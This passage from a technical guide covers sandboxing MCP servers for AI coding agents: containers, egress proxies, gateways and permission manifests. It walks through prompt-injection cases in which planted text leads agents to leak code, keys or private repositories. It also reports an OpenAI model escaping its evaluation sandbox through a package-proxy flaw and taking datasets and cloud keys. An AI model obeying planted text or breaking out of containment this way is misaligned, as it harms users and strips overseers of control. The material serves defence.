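Visual Studio Code is the only one of the three with a built-in switch for each server. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* describes rules that let a server write to certain folders, connect to certain domains, and stop it from reading certain folders. The rules can't restrict reading to a list of allowed folders, so the user has to name each folder the server should not read. The example in the documentation denies access to `.ssh`, which would leave a cloud provider's credentials readable elsewhere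 in the home directory.

When this sandbox is on, VS Code approves the server's tool calls automatically because the server runs in a "controlled environment". This is reasonable for a server with no network access, but it could be a bad tradeoff for a GitHub server. The sandbox would have to allow connections to GitHub, and the Pacman attack would then run without the approval prompt that might have stopped it.

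Isolating the agent more strongly doesn't necessarily isolate the servers it uses. Docker Sandboxes runs a coding agent in a small virtual machine, but its MCP gateway, which connects the agent to tools, starts local stdio servers on the laptop itself. Docker's *MCP gateway* documentation warns that these servers can access the laptop's files and network, and that a server started in a container there has only Docker's ordinary isolation, not that of the agent's virtual machine. The agent may therefore be unable to open the SSH key itself but still able to ask an unconfined server for it.

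### A container for the documentation task

The filesystem server in the documentation task needs to read the source code and save finished text. It needs no network, because it exchanges messages with the client through standard input and output. The developer can start it like this:

```bash
docker run --rm -i \
  --network none \
  --read-only \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
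  --mount type=bind,src=/home/dev/parser,dst=/project,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/dev/docs-out,dst=/output \
  docs-filesystem:1.0 /project /output
```

In the host's configuration file, `docker` becomes the server's launch command and the rest become its arguments. Each option removes something the server would otherwise have, or adds something it needs:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
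| `--rm -i` | Deletes the container when the server stops, and keeps standard input open for the client's messages |
| `--network none` | Leaves the server without any outside connection |
| `--read-only` | Stops the server from changing the files in its own image |
| `--user 1000:1000` | Runs the server under an ordinary account, often the developer's own number on Linux |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Takes away the special rights that an administrator has inside a container |
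| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | Stops programs in the container from gaining rights while they run |
| First `--mount` | Makes the project visible as `/project`, for reading only |
| Second `--mount` | Makes one folder writable, as `/output` |

The container does not mount the home directory, so the SSH key is not in its filesystem. The developer must build or download the image in advance, because a command that fetches the package at startup would fail without a network. The server therefore changes version only when the developer installs a new one.

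The policy makes the work slightly less convenient. The assistant has to request `/project/main.py` instead of the path on the laptop, and the developer has to copy the finished README out of `docs-out`. The server can also read everything in the project folder, including any `.env` file with API keys, so the developer should move such files elsewhere.

The fetch server should have its own container with a network connection and no folders from the laptop. If someone exploits a flaw in the server or takes over its code, they will find no project files in the container.

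A Git server can't use the first policy, because staging a file writes to the repository's index and object store, so the policy Huang and colleagues used for `git_add` left the workspace writable. Hosts restrict writes to Git's files to different degrees. By default, Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only for sandboxed commands, which would block staging. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime protects only `.git/hooks` and `.git/config`, so staging still works, but a process can't add a hook or filter for Git to run later.

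The second compromise also works in a container, where the developer can mount the repository as writable and then mount `.git/config` and `.git/hooks` over it as read-only. In sandbox-runtime, it works less well on Linux, where the list of protected paths is built at launch and doesn't include repositories created during the session. On macOS, sandbox-runtime checks each write, so it protects new repositories too.

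### Which attacks the containers stop

Suppose the developer runs the filesystem, fetch and Git servers in containers like these, and connects any other servers in the usual way. The earlier attacks would then turn out as follows:

| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a neighboring folder such as `parser-old` | Fails | The folder isn't mounted |
| Following a link to the SSH key, or swapping a file after the check | Fails | The key has no path inside the container |
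| `git_init` on the SSH folder | Fails | The Git server can't see the folder |
| Adding a Git filter through the filesystem server | Fails | The server can't write to the project |
| An update to the filesystem server that steals SSH keys | Fails | The server has neither the keys nor a connection |
| Reading source code and sending it out through the fetch server | Succeeds | The model passes the text from one server to the other |
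| The pull request in the Pacman case | Succeeds | Every call uses access that the user granted |
| The altered tool description in the WhatsApp case | Succeeds | The hostile server only has to supply text |
| The blind copies from `postmark-mcp` | Succeeds | The server has to reach the email service |
| A new server entry with a hostile launch command | Succeeds | The host starts the new program outside the containers |

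Isolating each server process separately does not prevent the source code leak, because the filesystem server reads a permitted file and the fetch server makes a permitted connection, so neither crosses its boundary. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) argues more generally that network isolation offers limited protection when an agent can use several servers, because the agent connects their networks.

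Still, the containers greatly reduce what planted text can make the agent leak, because the local servers can supply only the project's files instead of any file the developer's account can read. The gain is worthwhile for a developer whose laptop holds credentials for a company's production systems, but small if the project itself is the secret.

An unconfined tool can let an agent bypass the boundaries around other tools. If planted text leads the agent to request an SSH key that the filesystem server cannot see, the agent may try the host's built-in file reader instead. The developer can prevent this by running the whole host in a container or virtual machine, which Anthropic recommends when an agent works without asking for permission. But then the host and all its servers share one boundary. OpenAI warns that a malicious project in such a container can steal anything inside it, including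 Codex login credentials. The safest arrangement is therefore one boundary around the host and a smaller one around each server, though this takes more setup.

### Mistakes that undo isolation

Mounting the home directory in a server's container defeats the container's purpose, because the server regains access to every key stored there. Developers may do this when a server fails to find a settings file. Making the mount read-only doesn't help much, since stealing a key only requires reading it.

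Mounting the Docker socket, the channel through which programs send commands to Docker, is worse. On many machines, Docker runs with administrator rights. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how a server with the socket can start a new container with extra privileges and the laptop's whole disk mounted. Docker treats this as a legitimate request. The catalogue advises against ever mounting the socket in an MCP server's container, and the only safe exception would be a server that the developer trusts as much as an administrator.

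Secrets in environment variables enter the container without any mount. A developer who passes an API key this way exposes it to all code in the server process and usually to the programs it starts. Linux also makes a process's environment available as a readable file, so a file-reading tool with a flawed path check could return the key even when no folder from the laptop is mounted.

Any credential the server needs should work only for this task. Better still, the server may not need to hold the credential at all. Claude Code can give a sandboxed shell command a placeholder instead of a token, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real token in requests to approved sites. This works only for sandboxed shell commands, so a developer would need a similar arrangement for an MCP server.

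An attack can also escape the sandbox through writable folders. OpenAI warns that scripts, build steps and shell startup files written inside the sandbox may run later outside it. The output folder in the documentation task should therefore hold only text for a person to read. Hostile code in the container could also leave a symbolic link in `/output` that points to the SSH key's path on the laptop. The link leads nowhere inside the container, but a program on the laptop that opens it later will read the key.

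Even a correctly configured sandbox can have flaws, and researchers occasionally find new ways to escape containers. *MCP-38* recommends installing updates promptly, combining layers such as a container, seccomp and AppArmor, and watching for unexpected system calls. It also cites the `mcp-remote` flaw as an example of a sandbox escape, which is misleading because hosts normally started that program without a sandbox. A container could have limited the damage.

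### The NSA's advice

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA recommends treating every MCP tool call as potentially high-risk. It suggests isolating each tool with AppContainers, seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux, none of which is available on macOS. It also advises operators to block a server at runtime from any files or internal networks it doesn't need, and to confine tools so that an attacker who compromises one can't move on to other systems.

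A single server process often provides many tools, and a sandbox around the process gives all of them the same access. If one tool reads private files and another connects to the internet, the process needs both permissions. To separate them, the developer would have to run two copies of the server with different tools enabled, or choose servers with fewer tools.

The NSA also recommends running servers locally when they process private data, to reduce the risk of leaks to an outside operator. A local server without a sandbox creates another risk, because it can read far more than the data it is meant to process. The advice works well when combined with a container like the one for the filesystem server. For servers that need network access, such as the fetch server, the agency also recommends a filtering proxy that permits only specific addresses and methods, since `--network none` would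 stop them from working.

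## Controlling where the server can connect

Egress control limits the outgoing connections a process may make. Ideally, a server that needs the network, such as the fetch server, can contact only the few places its task requires.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If the developer confines the filesystem server to the project folder but leaves its network open, the server can still send everything it can read off the laptop, including the source code and any `.env` file the developer forgot to move. A hostile update like the one to `postmark-mcp` could upload the whole folder as soon as the host started the server.

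If the developer restricts only a server's network access, the server can't contact an attacker's site itself, but it can write files that unconfined programs will later run. In Cyata's attack, the agent used the Filesystem server to write a script, and Git ran it. Blocking the Filesystem server's network access would not have stopped the script from making connections, because a different server started it.

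A program with unrestricted file access may be able to change the network limits. Anthropic warns that if a user turns off file isolation in Claude Code's sandbox, a command can edit Claude Code's settings file to give itself more access on the next run. With file isolation on, the sandbox blocks commands from changing those settings, even in folders where they are allowed to write. It also blocks them from changing the project's list of MCP servers, because Claude Code would run a newly added server outside the sandbox.

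Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing with both filesystem and network limits reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Because people refuse so few prompts, this probably improves security too, although Anthropic counted prompts, not attacks.

### How an egress proxy works

Egress control for a server takes three steps:

1. Remove the server's direct network access. On Linux, a separate network namespace with no outside connection does this. On macOS, a Seatbelt profile can block every connection except the one to the proxy.
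2. Run a proxy outside the sandbox and give the server a connection to it. A proxy is a program that makes connections on behalf of others. With `--network none`, the developer can mount a Unix socket, a file through which two programs on the same machine exchange data.
3. Have the proxy compare each requested destination with an allowlist, a list of permitted hosts and ports, and refuse everything else.

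The first step is essential because a program normally learns about the proxy from environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which it can ignore. If the direct route is still open, hostile code can use it. Once the developer has closed that route, a program that ignores the proxy can't connect at all, even if it is harmless. Anthropic notes that the `fetch()` function in Node.js, on which many MCP servers run, ignores these variables by default. Most database drivers ignore them too.

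ToolHive, a program from the company Stacklok, runs each local MCP server in a container and puts an egress proxy in front of it by default. The user can allow all destinations or only selected ones. A profile in the format shown in Stacklok's *Who are your MCP servers talking to?* could limit the fetch server to two documentation sites:

```json
{
  "network": {
    "outbound": {
      "allow_host": ["docs.python.org", "nodejs.org"],
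      "allow_port": [443],
      "insecure_allow_all": false
    }
  }
}
```

If planted text leads the agent to request a page from the attacker's site, the proxy blocks the connection. According to Stacklok's *Network isolation*, the proxy handles only HTTP and HTTPS, so a server that needs another protocol has to run without it.

An allowlist prevents the assistant from reading a library's documentation on an unlisted site until the developer adds that site. Claude Code starts with an empty list and asks the user about each new domain, which brings back approval fatigue. A strict setting refuses unlisted domains without asking. No allowlist is useful for an agent that has to browse the open web, so keeping private data out of that session is better protection.

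### What the proxy can read of encrypted traffic

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses. To reach `https://api.github.com/user`, the server asks the proxy for a tunnel to `api.github.com` on port 443. The proxy checks that name, opens the connection and passes encrypted data in both directions. It can't read the path, the type of request, the login token or the content.

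The proxy also can't verify that the server uses the site it named. Many websites share the machines of a content delivery network. In domain fronting, a program requests a tunnel to a permitted site on such a network, then requests a different site inside the encrypted connection. Several large networks now reject these mismatched requests, but Anthropic still lists domain fronting as a possible way around its sandbox's allowlist.

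A TLS-terminating proxy closes this gap by decrypting the traffic, inspecting it and encrypting it again before sending it on. The developer has to install the proxy's certificate inside the sandbox so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real site. Someone has to maintain that certificate, and the proxy handles every password and document in readable form.

Decrypting traffic also doesn't guarantee stricter rules. Docker says its sandbox proxy decrypts traffic, but a practitioner's test published on DZone, a site for programmers, found that the network policy filters only by hostname. Claude Code's experimental decryption setting also adds no content filtering.

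### Name lookups and internal addresses

A sandbox that blocks every connection can still leak data if it allows DNS lookups. To look up a name, a program sends a query to a resolver, which forwards it to the name server responsible for that domain. Hostile code can put stolen data into the first part of a name under an attacker's domain, and the attacker, who controls that domain's name server, reads the data from the incoming query. A name holds about 250 characters, so sending a short private key takes only a few lookups. The attacker can also send commands back in the answers.

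The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found this channel in Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents. Amazon had advertised complete isolation in the tool's "Sandbox" mode, but the mode allowed DNS queries, which BeyondTrust used to get an interactive shell. After BeyondTrust published the finding in March 2026, Amazon took further steps, and in April BeyondTrust reported that the channel no longer worked. The product isn't an MCP server, but a container with a DNS resolver would have the same weakness.

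The remedy is to stop the sandboxed program from doing its own DNS lookups. The program gives the proxy a hostname, and the proxy checks it against the allowlist before looking up the address, because looking up a forbidden name would itself deliver the data. With `--network none`, lookups fail inside the container. Docker instead gives its sandboxes an internal resolver that applies the network policy.

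A permitted domain name can point to an internal address, as in server-side request forgery, so the proxy has to check the IP address after the lookup. The danger is greater here because the proxy runs outside the sandbox, where `127.0.0.1` means the laptop itself, with its databases and test sites. Without the check, a server with no network access of its own could use the proxy to reach services that the sandbox was supposed to hide.

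Until version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address a permitted name resolved to. It now blocks names that resolve only to the machine itself or to link-local addresses, the range that includes the cloud metadata service. It still connects to private addresses such as `10.0.0.5` if the user has allowed the name, because companies use them for intranet sites. Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends that clients running on servers also block private ranges, and suggests Smokescreen, an egress proxy designed to block internal destinations. ToolHive blocks the names through which a container can reach its host machine, even when the user allows every other destination. If the user permits access to the host, the server can reach any port there, including ports the profile doesn't list.

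### Permitted services where the attacker has an account

Suppose the allowlist for a GitHub server contains only `api.github.com`. An attacker can open a GitHub account, create a repository and put a token for it in the planted text or in a hostile update to the server. Code in the sandbox then uses that token to upload the project to the attacker's repository. The proxy allows the upload because it checks only the hostname, which is on the allowlist. Restricting the permissions of the developer's own token doesn't help because the upload doesn't use it.

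The same applies to any service where strangers can store or publish things, such as cloud storage, package registries and chat platforms. Wildcard entries make this worse. Docker warns that the default list for its sandboxes includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services besides the AI ones an agent needs, and advises users to remove entries they don't use. A site such as `docs.python.org` is a fairly safe entry because outsiders can't open accounts there.

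A permitted service can also have a flaw that lets an agent out. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox during an internal evaluation. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) explains that the model exploited a vulnerability in a package proxy, a server that downloads software for machines in the sandbox. The proxy was on the allowlist, and the model reached the internet through it within an hour. It then got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took datasets and cloud keys. A developer therefore has to trust the software of every service on the allowlist.

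### Rules for methods, paths and accounts

A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply narrower rules. For a GitHub server they could look like this:

| Rule | Must the proxy decrypt? | What planted text could still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Only `api.github.com` on port 443 | No | An upload to the attacker's repository |
| Only GET requests, which normally just read | Yes | Reading private repositories into the model's context |
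| Only paths for one repository | Yes | Publishing private text in that repository, if it is public |
| Only the developer's own account | Yes | Anything that account may do, including commenting on the attacker's public repository |

These rules take work to write and maintain because they depend on how each service's API is built. GitHub's GraphQL interface, for example, uses POST requests even to read data and has a single path for all repositories. A GET-only rule would break tools that use it, and a path rule couldn't limit access to particular repositories. The proxy would have to parse each query, and its owner would have to update the rules when GitHub changed the interface.

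Anthropic built a proxy of this kind for the web version of Claude Code. Git runs inside the sandbox and logs in to the proxy with a credential that works only there. The proxy checks each request, for example whether a push goes to the configured branch, and only then adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request. Building such a proxy is worth the effort for a company that handles one protocol for many users.

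A developer with a personal laptop is usually better off with a short list of allowed hostnames and a token limited to one repository. The University of Cambridge advises its staff to start with a profile that denies connections by default and to widen it deliberately. Removing old entries also has to be deliberate, because nothing breaks when an unnecessary one stays on the list.

### Keeping the credential outside the sandbox

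A proxy that can modify requests can also keep secrets out of the server. Similarly, Claude Code gives shell commands placeholder tokens, which its proxy replaces with real credentials.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes this arrangement for Docker's sandboxes, where the proxy overwrites the login header of each matching request. In the DZone test, the agent made authenticated requests throughout the session, but a search of its environment for keys and tokens found none. Seven attempts to get past the sandbox's boundary also failed. The test was informal and covered one product, so it doesn't show that the boundary would hold against a skilled attacker.

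Credential injection prevents token theft. If a flawed path check lets an attacker read the server's environment, the attacker gets only the placeholder, which is useless on another machine. Overwriting the header also makes the upload to the attacker's repository harder, because the proxy replaces the attacker's token with the developer's, which normally can't write there. Code in the sandbox could still send data out by commenting on a public repository the attacker owns.

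The server can still misuse the credential while it runs. In the Pacman case, the proxy would have added the developer's token to the requests that read the private repositories and to the one that opened the public pull request. Docker's sandboxes create a similar risk when they forward access to the SSH agent, a program on the laptop that holds the keys and signs login requests. Code in the sandbox can't copy a key, but it can request signatures and so log in as the developer wherever the network policy allows SSH connections.

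In Claude Code, the user can specify which hosts receive the real value of each masked credential. If the user names none, the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to every permitted host, including any that the developer added for an unrelated reason.

Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature computed from their contents, so Claude Code's proxy has to re-sign them with the real key. It can't re-sign streaming uploads, so it refuses to forward them.

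### Gateways that inspect tool calls

An egress proxy handles network connections. An MCP gateway sits between the host and the servers and handles tool calls, so it can read each call's tool name, arguments and result. Errico and colleagues recommend a gateway as the single point where an organization enforces its rules.

Docker (2025) released an open-source example, the MCP Gateway, in July 2025. The host connects only to the gateway. When a tool call arrives, the gateway finds the right server, starts it in a container if necessary, supplies its credentials and forwards the call. Developers can expose only selected tools, or add an interceptor, which is their own program that the gateway runs before or after each call. According to Docker, logging and scanning for secrets in both directions are on by default. Docker lists no default for two other protections, `--verify-signatures` for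 server images and `--block-network` for forbidden network resources, so a developer who wants them should set them explicitly.

This gateway gives the secret to the server, unlike a proxy that adds credentials to requests. That is tidier than keeping keys in each host's configuration file, but a malicious server still receives its key.

A gateway can't inspect connections that a server opens on its own. The following table compares it with an egress proxy that checks hostnames without decrypting traffic:

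| Attack | MCP gateway | Egress proxy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent puts an API key into the address of the attacker's web page | Reads the whole address and may recognize the key | Refuses the site if it isn't on the list |
| The agent opens the Pacman pull request | Reads the text, which contains no recognizable secret | Allows the connection to GitHub |
| An updated server sends files to an unknown site | Has no tool call to inspect | Refuses the connection |
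| `postmark-mcp` adds a blind copy to an email | Reads only the correct recipient | Allows the connection to the email service |

The two controls complement each other, but neither stops the blind copy. A gateway also cannot control the host's built-in tools or any server that the developer connects to the host directly.

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) mapped academic and industry defenses for MCP in *MCP-DPT* and found that most focused on tools, leaving gaps in the host, the network transport and the supply chain through which users get servers. Gateways only partly correct this imbalance. The NSA calls security proxies that understand MCP limited and "still maturing", and advises caution when they handle sensitive data.

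The gateway can also have flaws, and it has access to every server behind it. Fluid Attacks' *Insecure service configuration In github.com/docker/mcp-gateway* describes a DNS rebinding flaw in Docker's gateway that let a malicious web page use any connected tool. Version 0.28.0 fixed it. The flaw affected only modes where the gateway listens on a network port, so developers who kept the default stdio mode were not exposed.

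## Permission policies for individual servers

The filesystem server's container in the documentation task was easy to configure because the developer knew the server needed two folders and no network. Few people will work out what access each server they install needs. With thousands of public servers, someone else has to write most of the policies, and users need a way to check whether those policies are right.

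A permission manifest is a file that lists the resources a server needs, so that a sandbox can block access to everything else. The most developed version for MCP is AgentBound, which Bühler and colleagues presented at FSE, a software engineering conference, in 2026. It consists of a manifest format, a container that enforces the manifest, and a program that drafts manifests from a server's source code.

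### The AgentBound manifest

The vocabulary comes from Android, where each app declares the permissions it needs. Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of AI agents from research papers, such as tutoring and fraud detection, and matched each one to the closest Android permissions. They compared the result with the permission system in macOS, dropped entries that make sense only on a phone, and added some that desktop programs need. This left 18 capabilities:

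| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read or set environment variables, run commands, manage processes |
| Network | Make outgoing connections, accept incoming ones, use Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, reading or writing the clipboard |

For the filesystem server, the manifest would look roughly like this:

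```json
{
  "description": "Reads source code and saves documentation",
  "permissions": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
}
```

The manifest doesn't name a folder, because its author can't know where a user keeps the project. When the server first starts, the user turns each general capability into a specific permission, such as reading `/home/dev/parser` and writing one README file. The fetch server's network capability likewise becomes a list of addresses. If the agent asks for a kind of access that the manifest lacks, such as environment variables, AgentBound stops the server. A developer whose server contacts only one service can put that service's address in the manifest, but folders that change between runs need the user's consent each time.

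### The enforcing container and the maps server

AgentBound runs each server in a Docker container and gives it only the approved folders and environment variables. A startup script installs the server's package, looks up the IP addresses of the approved sites, and sets a firewall to block connections to any other address.

An npm package can run a script during installation, after Docker has attached the project folder but before the firewall rules exist. So a hostile package could probably send the project's files over the network before the server starts. The rules also can't distinguish between websites that share an IP address, as many on a content delivery network do.

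Once the firewall is in place, it works well against a server that secretly changes its destination. Bühler and colleagues tested a malicious Google Maps server from a public dataset. Its place-lookup function first sets the address to `maps.googleapis.com`, then replaces it with a numeric address assembled from character codes, so anyone searching the source code for a suspicious address would find only lists of small numbers. The tool's description is ordinary, and the model calls the tool correctly. The container blocked the connection because the policy permitted only Google's address.

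That policy came from the original, harmless version of the server. If the attacker had also written the manifest, they could have listed the hidden address in it, and the user would have had to notice the address. A manifest is therefore most useful when a trusted server changes after someone has checked it.

The full set of tests went as follows:

| Malicious or vulnerable server | Result | Reason |
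|---|---|---|
| A server written to steal SSH keys | Blocked | The container didn't include the key |
| The maps server and a similar weather server | Blocked | The new address wasn't permitted |
| A time server whose description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers | Not blocked | The model makes the transfer through another server's permitted tool |
| A WeChat server open to SQL injection | Not blocked | The server needs the database |
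| Ten servers from a public security challenge | Six blocked, three not, one partly | The successful attacks altered only the model's behavior or the tool's output |

One tester approved the intended permissions throughout, so the experiment measured the container and not how well users choose.

Bühler and colleagues timed four common operations, such as reading a file and fetching a page, 1,000 times each. After startup, the container added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on macOS and 0.29 on Debian Linux. Even with the startup delay of a few hundred milliseconds, the slowdown is too small to justify leaving a server unconfined.

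### How accurate the generated manifests are

To draft a manifest, one language model reads the server's code and documentation five times, and a second model merges the five drafts. Bühler and colleagues did this for 296 of the 300 most popular servers in the PulseMCP registry, at a cost of about $99 for two complete runs with different vocabularies. They then sent the manifests for the top 96 servers to the developers and asked whether they were correct and complete:

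| Developers' response | Manifests |
|---|---|
| No reply | 71 |
| Accepted as correct and complete | 17 |
| Rejected as inaccurate | 4 |
| Still under discussion | 4 |

The widely quoted accuracy of 80.9% matches 17 acceptances out of 21 decisions, so it was not measured across 296 servers. With so few decisions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 92%. The developers also reviewed only general capabilities, without any folders or addresses, although specifying the address stopped the attack in the maps case.

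Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 capabilities (96.5%), but this includes easy cases, since most servers obviously don't need a camera or Bluetooth. Only 28 of the 48 generated manifests (58%) matched the handwritten version completely.

In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest lacked a capability that the researcher had included. None of the developers who replied had mentioned a missing capability, so a maintainer's quick "looks correct" may be a weak check. Omissions are safer than unnecessary permissions, which cause no visible problem, because a server that lacks a capability fails and somebody notices. One developer did catch an unnecessary permission, explaining that the server contacted only web services and did not need to read files.

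### Other ways to declare and check permissions

The `fs_scope` field that Huang and colleagues propose would give each tool its own writable and read-only paths. Like a tool annotation, the field would come from the server's author, but a client could enforce it. A tool would fail if its author declared too little access, and the user could see any excessive access before approving it. But because a sandbox gives all the tools in a process the same access, the client would have to run a separate process for each tool or give every tool the combined scope. The field also doesn't cover the network.

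*MCP-SandboxScan* describes a WebAssembly-based tool that audits a server by running it before anyone adopts it. The scanner, now called SandScope, puts distinctive marker text in environment variables, files and tool arguments, then searches for it in the output the model would receive. The researchers tried 91 popular repositories, but only 35 completed a first scan. Most of the others failed to build or start. In a deeper test of 33 servers, 12 returned marker text. Some of these results were harmless, such as when a server repeated an invalid argument in its error message.

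Comparing declared and observed network use is more useful for checking manifests. Four of the 33 servers showed network activity that their tools' metadata didn't indicate, and another 14 declared network-related abilities that the test never triggered. Running a server can therefore show that a declaration is incomplete, but not that an unused permission is unnecessary, because a different call might need it.

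Capability tokens attach permissions to individual calls. As *CAPMAS* (2026) explains, an ordinary login token mainly identifies its holder, whereas a capability token specifies what the holder may do. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines one as

c = (t, params, scope, ttl, σ)

where *t* is the tool, *params* the permitted arguments, *scope* the type of operation (read, write or execute), *ttl* the token's lifetime and σ a signature that prevents changes. A token for the documentation task could permit `read-file` on paths inside `/home/dev/parser` for one hour. A component outside the model checks all of this before each call.

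*CAPMAS* uses tokens that any holder can restrict further, which is useful when one agent delegates part of a task to another. To add a restriction, such as access to one project only, the holder computes a new signature from the old signature and the text of the restriction, and passes on only the new signature. The next agent can add more restrictions but can't remove any, because it doesn't have the earlier signature. However, tokens control only calls, and a hostile server can open a file with its ambient permissions without a token.

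Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMCP*, propose a more elaborate system for organizations. Users, agents, servers and data sources all have registered identities, and each call carries a record of who delegated it, how risky it is and how sensitive the data is. A policy engine then permits the call, denies it or permits it with conditions, such as hiding personal details in the result. They support the design with worked examples and a list of threats it should address, but not with experiments. The system would help a company with many users more than an individual developer.

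*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security research, describes another proposal, ETDI, in which a tool's provider signs its description and permissions. The host checks the signature, and any functional change requires a new signature and the user's approval again. This would have exposed the altered description in the WhatsApp attack. But a signature shows only who wrote a manifest and that nobody has changed it since, so a careless author can still sign one that grants too much access.

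ToolHive already adds permission declarations to the standard format for listing MCP servers, as Stacklok's *Registry JSON schema* shows. For example, the entry for a server that searches a vulnerability database permits connections only to `api.osv.dev` on port 443. According to Stacklok, many servers in ToolHive's registry, including GitHub's, have such default profiles, which ToolHive can enforce through its container and proxy. Users can therefore start with a prewritten policy, but only for servers in that registry.

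Desktop extensions use the MCPB format, which the Model Context Protocol project adopted in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic's *Build a desktop extension with MCPB* explains that an extension's manifest describes the server, how to run it and which settings it needs, and that users review the extension's permissions when they install it. The format does not confine the server to those permissions.

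In January 2026, the maintainer of a data-processing extension proposed a `filesystem_access` field for this format (jqnatividad, 2026, *Feature Request*). The maintainer objected that Claude Desktop warns users that any extension with file access can reach "everything on your computer", even if it opens only folders the user has selected. The field would give such extensions a milder warning. But the proposal is informational and leaves enforcement as an open question. Until something enforces the limit, the current warning is accurate, since a bug or a hostile update could reach every file in the account.

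| Policy | Who writes it | What enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBound manifest | The server's developer, from a generated draft | A container | Research prototype |
| `fs_scope` | The server's developer | The client | Proposal |
| Capability tokens | Whoever issues the token | A check before each call | Research designs |
| SMCP policies | An organization | A policy engine and the tool service | Proposal |
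| `filesystem_access` | The extension's developer | Nothing | Proposal |
| ToolHive profiles | The registry or the user | A container and a proxy | In use |
| Tool locks in Claude Desktop | A company's administrator | The host | In use |

According to Anthropic's documentation, the tool locks in the last row let an administrator set each tool of a managed server to allow, ask or blocked. These settings control whether the agent may call a tool, but they don't limit what the server process can reach.

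### Harm within the granted permissions

Even if every policy for the documentation task is correct, a secret can leak without any server exceeding its permissions. The filesystem server can read the project and write the README, and the fetch server can contact only two documentation sites. A comment in a third-party library's source code contains an instruction to include the project's test configuration in the README. The agent copies an API key from that configuration into the README, and the developer later publishes the file.

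Bühler and colleagues call this limit of access control the semantic gap. The operating system allows a write to a permitted file whether the text is useful documentation or a secret. The Pacman pull request and the emails that `postmark-mcp` copied to its developer are also examples of this gap.

Some misuses of a granted permission are easier to prevent. Li and colleagues describe agents that move from listing files to deleting them because one tool permission covers both. A finer policy can separate the two operations, but a list of files and addresses cannot distinguish a README that contains a key from one that doesn't.

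### Permissions for a single task

One defense is to grant only the permissions the current task needs and revoke them afterwards. *AgentCap* (2026) issues and revokes capabilities while an agent runs. It cites Progent and MiniScope as earlier systems that restrict tool calls through written policies or task-specific permissions. In the Pacman case, limiting access to one repository would have stopped the leak. In the README case, the developer could exclude the test configuration from the session.

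The tests by Huang and colleagues showed that narrow permissions can leave a tool usable, but they covered only one ordinary operation per tool. A longer task is more likely to need access nobody predicted. An agent may not know which libraries to look up until it has read the code, so a list of allowed websites fixed at the start could stop it halfway.

### Tracking data between tools

CaMeL, Fides and RTBAS, which *AgentCap* also cites, take another approach and track data by labeling it with its source or sensitivity. A rule can then forbid sending anything derived from a private file to a public place, even when the tools that read the file and send the data are both permitted. This addresses the semantic gap more directly than a list of resources does.

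CaMeL also separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls, while another, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. CaMeL's developers reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest loss in exchange for a guarantee about data flow, though AgentDojo's tasks don't necessarily resemble a developer's work.

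Simpler rules can block more legitimate work. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* proposes rules about which tool may follow another, each set to allow, deny or audit. A rule that denies `web-fetch` after `read-file` would prevent the agent from putting source code in a web address. It would also break the documentation task, in which the agent reads the code before looking up the libraries. Setting the rule to audit would let the task continue, but would only record a leak, not prevent it.

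Labels have a similar problem when they spread too far. The README draws on private source code, so a strict system would treat the whole file as private and block its publication, even if the task is to publish it. Someone has to decide when derived text is safe to release. Tracking in the host also can't detect what a server does internally, so it would miss the extra recipient that `postmark-mcp` added.

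### Confirming sensitive calls

The remaining option is to ask the user before a sensitive call. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so a user's approval is weak evidence that a call is safe. Asking probably works better when prompts are rare and specific. A host that tracks data could ask only before sending private text out, and show the user the text and its destination. Even then, the agent has to stop and wait for an answer, so how many tasks go unfinished depends on whether anyone is there to respond.

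### What Android's experience suggests

Declared permissions worked on Android partly because the operating system already isolated each app. An app ran under its own account and normally could not read another app's private data, and the system refused protected operations the app had not declared. The declarations also let researchers compare thousands of apps. A manifest for a local MCP server does not restrict the server unless the host or another program sandboxes it.

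The weaknesses of Android's permission system can easily carry over to MCP servers. Felt and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, examined 940 apps and found that about a third requested more permissions than they used. Developers have reason to request too many, because a missing permission breaks an app and an extra one causes them no problems. In a 2012 study by Felt and other colleagues, only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app. From 2015, Android asked for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them, which gave users more context but also meant more prompts.

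MCP manifests could easily become just as uninformative. Of the 296 generated manifests, 83.1% included permission to make outgoing connections, 79.6% to read environment variables, and 74.1% to read files. A user who sees nearly the same list for every server has little reason to read it. The specific folders and addresses are more useful, and AgentBound asks the user for them when the server runs. If it asks at every launch, people will probably approve out of habit.

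A host could avoid some of these prompts by using choices the user has already made. When the developer opens the project `/home/dev/parser` in the coding assistant, the host could attach only that folder to the filesystem server's container. It would then need to prompt the user only when a server requested something outside the project.
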